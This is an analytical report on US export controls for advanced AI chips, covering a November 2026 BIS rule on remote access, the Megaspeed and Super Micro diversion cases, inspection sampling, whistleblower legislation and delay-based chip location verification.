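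Operators already over the limit that want to continue have 90 days from 19 November, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The licence must be granted by then, so if reviews take 76 days, the average that chip companies reported for exports to allies in early 2025, an operator would have to file by 3 December. WilmerHale points out that the rule does not identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift. An operator that misses the date faces "future export restrictions", which presumably means trouble buying its next generation of chips.

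BIS also says that an older provision already required a licence if a restricted company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It says companies that broke this requirement "should" report themselves. Morrison Foerster call the rule's assertions about earlier deployments contestable. An operator that relied on BIS's former advice that renting out computing power fell outside the EAR has good reason to dispute them.

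### New destinations and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule

Separately from the test for remote access, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, whatever their intended use. BIS cites a higher risk of diversion. The four Southeast Asian countries are those whose chip imports rose sharply after the controls on China.

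Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if their supplier sends BIS monthly reports. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this provision, while a Malaysian company would need one to do the same. The American company would still need permission to rent more than 757 of those H100s to Chinese customers.

The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Defense and Energy have no part in that consultation, although both can object to individual licences. If a government tolerates evasion, Commerce says in the rule that it may respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations, The Vanguard USA reported.

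Holland & Knight lists the United Arab Emirates as another new destination, with an exception for deals that involve only approved companies. The other firms do not, but they may count it among the older destinations for which, according to Morrison Foerster, the rule restored licence requirements.

The same document formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. That rule would have required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, with an exception for 18 allies and partners. Licence applications for many other countries would have had a presumption of approval up to a national cap. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish them.

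In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The old text stayed in the regulations until the replacement came 18 months later. Some of its provisions restated earlier BIS guidance, so companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, the control on model weights, the exceptions for allies and small orders, and the scheme for approved data centres. It kept an exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips, and the worldwide reach of a "foreign direct product rule", which applies the EAR to chips made abroad if their production depended on certain American technology. TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's chips in Taiwan, so without this provision the controls would miss a large part of the supply.

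### A Commerce rule written by the Treasury

BIS normally drafts changes to the EAR, but in its announcement, BIS (2026) described this rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy. Agencies do not usually say in a press release that others wrote their rules. WilmerHale interprets the phrase as a sign of the split within the government over whether to issue the rule.

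Other reporting suggests the same. According to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*, The New York Times had reported allegations that Commerce Secretary Lutnick tried to weaken the restrictions on AI chip sales to China. This would explain why others took over the drafting, but the press release alone does not prove it. The Treasury could also have used the phrase to claim credit, or BIS could have used it to tell an unhappy industry whom to blame.

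The Treasury's influence was also unusual, because it has no role in the licensing procedure and sits on the End-User Review Committee only where appropriate. It still shaped the most important chip rule of the year, apparently because it had White House support. BIS has to read the comments, decide the licences and police the data centres, so the officials who chose the 12 million threshold may never see an application.

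BIS argues that existing controls make little sense without the rule. If the United States stops a Chinese company from buying 1,000 H100s but lets it rent the same 1,000 in Malaysia, the company can train the same model. In a letter of 15 November, Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had done this with advanced NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Rented chips are easier to take away than shipped ones, because the operator can cut off a tenant, but the tenant may already have trained its model by then.

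### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. A data centre that rents out computing power sends its customer none of these, and WilmerHale doubt that the Act supports everything in the new rule.

BIS's own conduct strengthens this doubt. It had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to foreign adversaries' use of AI chips through the cloud. Congress described the bill as an expansion of BIS's authority, and BIS apparently thought it needed that expansion. The bill attracted some support from both parties but did not pass, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January 2027. BIS has gone ahead without it and describes the rule as a "logical extension of existing controls".

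The argument is stronger for some parts of the rule than for others. Shipping new servers to a data centre that serves Chinese companies is an export, and BIS has long made exporters consider what the buyer will do with the goods. The licence requirements for the five countries are also conventional. The harder case is an operator that bought its chips lawfully two years ago and now signs a contract with a Chinese tenant. BIS argues that the chips have a new end use, and that a new end use within a country is a transfer. But the chips are still training models for a paying customer, and only the customer has changed. A court could reasonably see that as the sale of a service, in which case BIS would need Congress after all.

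Even if BIS lost that argument, it would still have some leverage over operators. Most will want newer chips within a few years, and BIS can refuse to license them. It can also add an operator to the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed four days after the rule took effect.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, obtained more than $4 billion worth of NVIDIA chips, according to a New York Times report cited in *Bessent says anyone at Nvidia should answer for chips reaching China* (Stanciuc, 2026). US investigators suspected that some of the chips had gone to China. Megaspeed denies this and says it complies with US export controls.

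The Commerce and Justice departments gave their account of the Megaspeed case in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. According to the summary in Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring for chip diversion found suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked NVIDIA for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

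In June 2025 BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. NVIDIA put the company on its internal "no sell" list that month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The joint statement announced no charges and did not name the regulations Megaspeed might have broken or the chips involved.

Singapore's police have also been investigating. They did not find enough evidence that the former chief executive had made false statements when buying servers, but they gave her a stern warning for providing false information about her role in the company. Their inquiry into Megaspeed and six other people was still open in mid-November, according to HK01's *美商務部聯手司法部查Megaspeed 澄清調查遭拖延傳聞*.

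Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List. Senator Tom Cotton asked Lutnick to investigate the company in October 2025, and Cantwell says Commerce had been receiving national security warnings about it since that autumn. On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that four agencies had wanted the listing for months but that Commerce "has the pen". Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026) names the four as the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative.

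Commerce listed Megaspeed ten days later, on 23 November, along with six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS said the companies posed a significant risk of diverting advanced computing products, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. That statement does not establish that any chips reached China.

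At least one of the other listings is in dispute. A Commerce official said that all six companies had some link to Megaspeed. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said that Apex had never diverted controlled chips, according to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*. If Apex asks to be removed, every department on the committee will have to agree. By May, BIS had approved the sale of 75,000 H200s to Alibaba, so the US government has judged the parent an acceptable customer and the subsidiary a significant risk. Both judgements could be right, since they concern different companies and deals, but BIS might find them awkward to explain together.

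### What the listing changes

Suppliers now need a licence to send Megaspeed anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications under a presumption of denial, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Goods already on their way had 30 days to arrive.

Chris McGuire, the former official who criticised the H200 approvals, thinks the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to NVIDIA chips. BIS left out the Footnote 4 designation it had previously given to Chinese companies listed over similar concerns. Footnote 4 brings more foreign-made goods under the EAR when a listed company is involved, and TSMC makes most of NVIDIA's AI chips in Taiwan.

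Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* points out that the EAR already cover the most advanced chips, wherever they are made, under the provision that survived the Diffusion Rule's repeal. The listing therefore does affect sales of an H100 made in Taiwan. The rule of 19 November already required a licence to send one to Singapore, and BIS will now presumably refuse that licence. McGuire's criticism holds better for less powerful chips made abroad, which Megaspeed may still be able to buy.

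If BIS omitted Footnote 4 by accident, adding it now could be harder than including it originally would have been. The addition would presumably count as a change to an existing entry, which takes a unanimous vote, so Commerce or any other member could block it at the committee stage.

The listing also came late, 17 months after NVIDIA, Megaspeed's most important direct supplier, had stopped selling to it. The listing adds a legal duty for everybody else, including server builders and resellers that never saw NVIDIA's internal list.

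### How Commerce could hold up the listing

On paper, Commerce should have lost this argument quickly. Of the agencies Bessent mentioned, the Trade Representative has no seat on the End-User Review Committee, but State, Defense and the Treasury would have had a majority of three votes out of five if the Treasury took part. Without the Treasury, State and Defense would have had two votes out of four and needed Energy, which Bessent did not mention. Even a tie would have sent the case to the next level.

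Appeals would not have taken long either. The committee has 30 days to vote. If the upper levels follow the timetable for licences, they take about 16 days each, and a department then has five days to appeal to the President. Even if Commerce had fought the proposal at every level, it would have reached the President about 67 days after circulation. The President has no deadline, but if the chair had circulated the proposal in the autumn of 2025, it would have reached the President by early 2026.

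Commerce can delay a proposal before the 30 days begin. The period starts when the chair, who comes from Commerce, circulates the proposal to the other members. BIS's procedures make the chair responsible for this but set no deadline. The other departments can appeal the outcome of a vote, but the procedures give them no appeal if there has been no vote. Commerce can also cause delay after the decision, because BIS drafts the entry for publication and has no deadline for that either.

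We do not know whether Commerce used either opportunity. Bessent's remark about the pen fits both, but he could have been describing informal discussions in which no department submitted a written proposal. In that case, the other departments would share the blame, since any of them could have submitted one.

There may also have been a general freeze on new listings. Before 23 November 2026, BIS had last added companies to the list on 9 October 2025, in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). In June 2026 Reuters reported that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. The Business Times repeated this in its report on the listing, *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*. A policy on that scale probably needed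 at least the White House's tolerance. A freeze would explain why Commerce listed nobody for 13 months, but it would not explain as well why a Singaporean company had to wait when several departments wanted to act.

Commerce denies neglecting the case. The joint statement says that it was correcting inaccurate reports, and it credits the investigation to the department's "excellent work" under Lutnick. It adds that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six other chip-smuggling investigations, and that Commerce's penalties in export cases are 18 times higher than under the Biden administration. These points answer the charge that Commerce did nothing, but they do not explain the missing listing. According to Legal 500, the statement never mentions the Entity List.

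A public listing can warn a suspect and spoil a criminal investigation. That would have been a good reason to delay listing Megaspeed in 2024, but it is a much weaker one after June 2025, when US agents entered the company's premises and questioned its chief executive. Senator Pete Ricketts said after the listing that Commerce still had to explain why it took so long, and House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether NVIDIA influenced the department's handling of the case.

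Three days before the listing, Ricketts was promoting the MEGA Act, a bill to impose immediate licence requirements on Megaspeed and give Commerce 30 days to decide whether to list it. The bill would have set the missing deadline only for Megaspeed. A rule that started the committee's 30-day period when a department submits a proposal would cover the other companies too.

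## Checking chips after delivery

BIS approves sales largely on what buyers declare, and it often has to send someone to verify those declarations, a visit it calls an end-use check. Officials may visit before approval to check whether the buyer is genuine, or after delivery to check whether the goods are where the licence allows, which is called a post-shipment verification.

### Who can visit, search and arrest

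The BIS staff who make these visits are called export control officers. They work from US embassies and consulates, and most cover several countries. They can ask to see a building or a document, but they have no police powers abroad, so a company or its government can refuse. BIS's special agents have police powers inside the United States. Three other bodies take over when goods cross the US border or a case becomes criminal.

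| Body | Where it works | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| BIS export control officers | US embassies and consulates | Visit companies that agree to it and deal with the host government |
| BIS special agents | Mainly the United States | Demand records, search with a warrant, seize goods, make arrests |
| Customs and Border Protection | US ports, airports and land borders | Open, detain and seize shipments; read export filings |
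| Homeland Security Investigations | The United States, with some staff abroad | Investigate smuggling, search with a warrant, make arrests |
| Justice Department | US courts | Bring charges, seek extradition, prison terms and forfeiture |

Customs officers have the broadest powers to open boxes, but many AI chips never pass through US customs. A server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia does not enter a US port, so the first American official to see it may be an export control officer, and such an officer may never visit.

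BIS can fine a company without going to court. The maximum is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, according to *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters, 2026). Peters, who runs BIS's enforcement unit, told Congress that this was too little to deter violators and that the maximum for illegal weapons exports is about $1.2 million. The difference hardly matters for AI chips, because twice the value of any order above $600,000 is already more than $1.2 million, and orders for data centres are usually far larger than $600,000.

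### Officers, checks and money

Export control officers carried out over 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024, according to the findings of a House bill on Congress.wiki. The figure covers all dual-use goods, and it is unclear how many of the checks involved AI chips. BIS processed over 45,000 licence applications in 2024, or about 32 for every check. By spring 2026, BIS had still not published the annual reports that might have included a later count.

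BIS had only 11 such officers abroad as of 2025, according to a bill summary on Congress.wiki (2025). If a similar number made the 1,400 checks, each did about 127 a year, or one every two working days, including travel. One officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge*. In November 2026, BIS introduced new licence requirements for five countries because of the risk of diversion, and four of them are in that region.

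The reported number of enforcement officials overseas has since grown. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that BIS wanted to increase it from 25 to 65. The 25 may be funded posts, some of them still empty. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) gives the figures for the whole bureau.

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
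| BIS as a whole | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

BIS's fiscal 2027 request includes 290 more special agents and 38 engineers who would help with licensing decisions and serve as technical witnesses in criminal cases, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*. Congress decides how much of this to fund. For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed a 123% increase for enforcement, but Congress approved about 40%, raising the unit's budget from $87 million in fiscal 2025 to $122 million.

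Commerce Secretary Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported. Peters counted $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution for fiscal 2025, more than three times what the unit cost. But much of the money in BIS's recent cases came from a few settlements with large companies, such as $95 million from Cadence, which makes chip-design software, and $252 million from Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment. An officer counting servers in Johor will probably never bring in that much, so fines are a poor measure of whether BIS needs more people abroad.

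A better argument would start from how many sites BIS needs to visit and how long each visit takes. BIS does not seem to have made that calculation. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the bureau had no long-term workforce plan and estimated its staffing needs year by year for its budget request. At the 2024 pace, 65 officers could make about 8,300 checks a year, but a proper inspection of a large data centre takes much longer than a visit to a small trading company.

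### A visit to a data centre

BIS needs consent to check chips abroad. US officers generally go through the host government, which may send its own people along, as Singapore's police did at Megaspeed. The company must also agree. Its licence may already require it to accept visits, but in practice BIS can do little on the day if the company refuses entry. Asking for consent also gives the company notice, and therefore time to hide any violations.

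Avellar and Grunewald describe what should happen next, combining current practice with their own proposals, such as an online platform through which companies would send BIS their documents.

The company first hands over its licence, its statement of end use, a list of chips with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and the shipping and receiving logs. It also names everyone who will accompany the inspectors. On arrival, the inspectors compare the people present with that list and check their credentials.

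The inspectors then choose chips at random from the inventory, find them in the racks and read the serial numbers. They should also test whether the equipment works and look for moved or replaced labels. They photograph what they have checked, with the time and place embedded in the picture. Their final report lists the serial numbers, any discrepancies, the company's explanations and their recommendations to BIS.

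BIS can check the serial numbers only if it has a list to compare them with. Avellar and Grunewald think a visit can still be useful without a list, because an inspector who expects several thousand chips and finds a building that could not hold them has learned enough to open an investigation. A visit of this kind can only detect very large shortfalls.

A failed or inconclusive check can lead BIS to put the company on a watch list, take away its export privileges or open a criminal case.

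### When a government refuses

BIS cannot force a foreign government to allow a visit, so it puts pressure on the company instead. The Unverified List names foreign parties that BIS could not confirm as genuine, often because no check took place. BIS can add a name without a vote of the End-User Review Committee. Exporters then cannot use licence exceptions to supply a listed company, and they need a signed statement from it before they send goods that require no licence.

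Being on the Unverified List is a mild penalty for a buyer of advanced chips. Exporters generally need a licence to ship H100s to Malaysia or China anyway, so the listing mostly gives BIS another reason to refuse. The more serious threat is being added to the Entity List. Under a policy that BIS announced in October 2022, if the host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days, it starts the process for the Entity List.

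China was the main reason for the policy. Under a 2004 understanding, US officers arrange their visits through the Chinese Ministry of Commerce, whose officials normally attend. The ministry can therefore delay a check by not scheduling it, and BIS had been waiting a long time for some. In December 2022, two months after the announcement, BIS removed about two dozen Chinese companies from the Unverified List because the visits had finally happened. It moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List because their government was still blocking checks.

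So the deadlines appear to have worked, at least when BIS looked ready to carry out the threat. The threat is harder to believe now. BIS added nobody to the Entity List from October 2025 to November 2026, reportedly to avoid tension with Beijing, while it was approving sales of 879,868 chips to China. BIS would need the same ministry to schedule any in-person checks on who uses those chips, so it could not make surprise visits.

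### How many serial numbers to read

An inspector cannot read every serial number in a building with 20,000 chips, and does not need to. If a known share of the declared chips is missing and the inspector picks at random, the probability of finding at least one gap is:

probability = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number checked)

If 5% of the chips are missing, an inspector who checks 59 serial numbers at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Each pick has a 95% chance of landing on a chip that is present, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. For the same chance of finding a missing chip, the inspector needs 299 checks if 1% are missing and nearly 3,000 if 0.1% are.

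The number of chips an inspector needs to check depends little on how many the site holds. A sample of 59 is enough for 2,000 chips or 100,000. At a small site the inspector can check slightly fewer, because each check leaves a smaller pool of unchecked chips in which a gap could go unnoticed. If 10 of 1,000 chips are missing, checking about 260 is enough, compared with 299 at a large site with the same share missing.

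But the same percentage means more chips at a larger site. At a site with 100,000 H100s, 1% is 1,000 chips, more than the 758 that take a data centre over BIS's limit for remote access by Chinese companies. If those 1,000 were missing, an inspector who checked only 59 chips would have a 45% chance of noticing.

The formula also treats every chip as an independent draw. H100s usually sit eight to a server, and whoever diverts them will probably take whole servers. An inspector who opens eight servers and checks all 64 chips has in effect made only eight draws. If 5% of the servers are missing, the probability of finding a gap falls to 34%. To get the full benefit of 59 checks, the inspector has to check chips in 59 different servers.

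Lawful repairs can also cause mismatches between a data centre's list and its chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. If a data centre's list is a year out of date and its chips fail at that rate, 300 random checks have a 74% chance of including at least one chip that a technician has lawfully replaced. An inspector looking for a 1% gap would then get so many false alarms that a single mismatch would prove little. So the owner has to record each replacement as it happens, and the inspector has to be able to trust the record.

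### What the Super Micro indictment alleges

These calculations all assume that a chip with the right serial number is the right chip. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants exploited that assumption.

An indictment that the Justice Department unsealed in March 2026 concerns servers worth about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, according to CFO Dive. A company in South-East Asia received the servers, and prosecutors say the defendants worked with it to send servers on to China in unmarked boxes. They allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas to hide this.

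The replicas allegedly deceived Super Micro's own compliance staff, among others. The defendants then prepared replicas for a Commerce Department post-shipment verification in December 2025, according to Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say surveillance cameras filmed some of the preparations (Fortune, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to have everyone's name beforehand because one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. As of March 2026, one of the three defendants was a fugitive and the other two had not yet entered pleas (The Washington Times, 2026).

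If the allegations are true, testing whether a few servers worked would have been far more effective than checking more labels. An inspector who reads only labels would miss the replicas whether they checked 59 or 5,000. If half the servers in a room are replicas, trying to switch on five chosen at random has a 97% chance of exposing at least one.

Such a test was difficult because the replicas were in warehouses, where servers sit in boxes without power or cooling. But the location was also a reason for suspicion, since companies buy AI servers to run them, and expensive machines earn nothing while they sit in storage for months. An officer who asked when the equipment would go into service, and came back on that date, would have been much harder to deceive.

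The December visit may not have fooled BIS, despite the headlines. Kessler told Congress that BIS agents helped obtain the indictment, and the charges came only three months after the visit. The agents may have suspected the buyer beforehand.

### Officers, exporters or private auditors

Avellar and Grunewald argue that BIS will remain too small to do most of the checking, even with $450 million. They want exporters and private auditors to do more of it.

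| | Cost | Independence | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS officers | High for BIS: travel and scarce staff | No stake in the sale, but diplomacy can affect where they go | Need the host government and the company to agree |
| Exporters | Low, since they already hold many of the papers | Weak, because they profit from the sale | Can write inspection rights into the contract |
| Accredited auditors | Mostly falls on companies, once BIS has set up accreditation | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Need a contract or licence condition, and must obey local law |

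Exporters are the cheapest choice but the least independent. They are well placed to check who owns a new customer, because they have to ask anyway. But they have a financial reason not to report that a major customer's chips are missing. Another weakness, suggested by the Super Micro allegations, is that an exporter's sales staff may work against an honest compliance team.

Private auditors would have less reason to protect the customer, provided that the exporter cannot hire the most lenient firm. BIS could borrow from its rules for the laboratories that test H200s before they go to China. Those laboratories have to meet conditions on independence, which PolicyRisk summarises, although the exporter still picks and pays them. For inspections abroad, it would be safer if BIS assigned the auditor and billed the exporter. Private auditors also have no equivalent of the understanding under which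 BIS officers visit companies in China.

Under the November 2026 rule, a data centre needs to show that Chinese companies together have access to no more than 12 million TPP. Auditors might be better suited than government officers to checking this. Avellar and Grunewald proposed that auditors review a cloud provider's allocation logs and bills to see how much computing each customer received, but when their study came out there was no general limit to check the results against. Auditors would have to adapt the method slightly, because the study adds up FLOP over time and the rule limits how much capacity is available at once. They could work out both figures from much the same records.

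Some checks don't require a visit. In a video inspection, the auditor watches a live feed and tells staff which rack to open or asks them to hold up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as moderately effective, since a company might stage the scene or generate a false video with AI. They also suggest random return requests, in which BIS names a few serial numbers and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. They rate these as highly effective, but that may be too optimistic. A chip diverted to southern China could be flown to Kuala Lumpur within 48 hours, although its owner would have to get it through customs twice without attracting attention. BIS could also use signals from the chips to decide which sites to visit.

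The study also rates on-site inspections "high". Its ratings are judgements that nobody has tested. I would reserve "high" for visits in which somebody switches the equipment on.

Congress may make audits more common. The Chip Security Act would require a security mechanism for exported AI chips, and one option is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026) objects in a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, that periodic visits need not be random, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditor arrives. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the objection seems right about the text that the House committee passed in March. Commerce could fix the problem by requiring audits at short notice when it writes the detailed rules.

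### The data centre scheme that BIS abolished

In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created the Data Center Validated End User status, which let a foreign data centre receive advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. The scheme lasted two years and dealt with consent and records before the chips arrived.

To get this status, an operator had to tell BIS about its current and potential customers, its business and its security, and agree to on-site inspections by US officials, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. The host government might have to promise to help with the inspections, according to Capacity Media's *New rules could boost Nvidia's sales to China under strict oversight*. Once approved, the operator kept an inventory log and reported to BIS twice a year.

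This scheme gave inspectors most of what they lack elsewhere: a right to visit, a current list of chips to check, and an operator with a strong reason to cooperate, because it could lose its status and go back to waiting for individual licences. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the scheme in two. According to Mondaq, companies from the United States and certain allied countries could get one authorisation for data centres almost anywhere, as long as they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in those countries. Others could get approval for particular locations, up to a fixed scale.

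The November 2026 rule abolished the scheme along with the rest of the Diffusion Rule, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) confirms. Avellar and Grunewald's study, published a few months earlier, cites the scheme's inventory logs as something BIS "already" required and could extend to other data centres. To require such logs now, BIS would need a new rule or conditions in individual licences.

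The new rule does require exporters to keep evidence of how a data centre checks its customers, and its exemption for American-owned data centres in the five new licensing countries requires monthly reports to BIS. A Malaysian operator knows which chips it has, but with the scheme gone, it doesn't have to send BIS a regular inventory unless a licence requires one.

BIS could restore most of the benefit without reviving the scheme by attaching conditions to each licence. It will have to decide many applications for Malaysia, Thailand and the other new destinations, and could reasonably require an up-to-date list of serial numbers and advance consent to visits.

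### Rewards for whistleblowers

Workers who build, move and store thousands of replica servers may know more than any inspector. Any of these workers could report the replicas to BIS, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay them for doing so.

Under the bill, a person whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026). In the House version, rewards apply to enforcement actions worth more than $1 million, according to FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026). For a fine of $95 million, like Cadence's, the reward would be $9.5 million to $28.5 million. The bill also promises confidentiality and protection from retaliation. Its sponsors modelled it on the Securities and Exchange Commission's rewards for reporting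 financial fraud.

The rewards would probably attract more reports about large American companies than about smugglers. A server builder with offices in California can pay a large fine, but a shell company in a rented warehouse may have nothing left to collect, which would leave no money for the 30% reward. Even so, some of the best witnesses to smuggling may work for the large companies that supply the smugglers.

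BIS would also have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Fines would pay for the rewards and for running the programme, but the bill provides no new money from Congress. Kessler says his enforcement staff already have more cases and leads than they can handle. Without more agents, meeting the deadlines could take them away from cases they had chosen themselves.

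The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the whistleblower bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) reports that the Senate passed its own version unanimously on 20 May and sent it to the House. There is no sign of a full House vote since then. Congress usually gets round such delays by adding a bill to the annual defence act. The Senate's draft of that act includes three bills on chip exports, among them the Chip Security Act, but the whistleblower bill was not one of the three listed in November by The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before new members take their seats on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

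## Developing technology to verify where chips are and what they do

BIS officers can visit only a small share of the buildings that hold American AI chips, but a check run over the internet could reach every connected chip daily. NVIDIA has built such a check, gives it to customers for free and runs the service behind it. Congress is close to passing a law that could make such checks compulsory.

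Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, mentions an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about half as many as BIS had approved for sale to China by May 2026. The estimate is very uncertain because researchers have to infer the amount of undetected smuggling from detected cases.

### Who builds it and who pays

In the scheme that Avellar and Grunewald describe, chip makers do most of the work, writing a firmware update and setting up a network of servers to check the chips. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimates that the update costs less than $1 million to develop and the servers cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is about 0.5% of the $2.4 billion that NVIDIA made from licensed chip sales to China in a single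 quarter. The estimates don't include the people who would investigate a chip that fails the check.

The public cost would also be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten employees for the extra work the bill creates, at a total cost of $12 million up to 2031. They would write the regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress, but the listed tasks do not include building or testing the technology.

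CBO also expects the cost to companies to stay below $214 million a year, but this estimate covers only the cost of giving Commerce the required information. It leaves out the cost of the checks themselves, because exporters of these chips already need a licence and new licence conditions do not count as a federal mandate.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill fits the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025, because it introduces measures such as location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. A revised version of the bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would have Commerce support research on stronger methods where necessary, but sets no budget for it. Commerce would consult Defense, State and Energy, which would not run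 programmes of their own. It could give the technical work to its standards laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would be better suited to it than a licensing bureau.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five ways to locate a chip: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and one form of geolocation, which times a chip's reply to a message, met all four conditions.

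The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. The result is strong for a model, but nobody has yet compared the two methods on real smugglers.

### Timing a chip's reply

The method, called delay-based or ping-based location verification, has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
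2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature with the chip's public key, which can confirm a signature but cannot create one.
4. The landmark converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old reply. The signature prevents a computer closer to the landmark from answering on the chip's behalf, unless somebody has extracted the key. The conversion in the last step is simple:

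maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200,000 km a second in optical fibre. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a signal is sent, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km from the sender. Some links are faster than ordinary fibre, so an inspector who suspects a sophisticated smuggler should use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, which raises the limit to 1,500 km.

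Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds, even at the speed of light in a vacuum. A signed reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out China. A landmark in Bangkok would need a reply within about 5.5 milliseconds to rule out China, because the Chinese border is only about 830 km away. This is why Avellar and Grunewald recommend a dense network of landmarks near places with a high risk of diversion.

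Signing also takes the chip time. If the landmark counts this as travel time, it overestimates the chip's maximum possible distance by 150 km per millisecond at the faster speed. This makes the test less precise but cannot make a distant chip look close.

A slow reply is weak evidence of where a chip is, because the chip may be far away, the network may be busy, or the owner may have delayed the reply on purpose. The method can confirm that a chip is near a landmark but cannot locate a chip that is somewhere else, so a chip that repeatedly fails the test needs another kind of check.

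The method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to the CSET estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but it may not be enough to detect a server's move from Singapore to Johor Bahru, just across the Malaysian border. It would also miss a move to another company's building in the same city. Either move could need a US licence.

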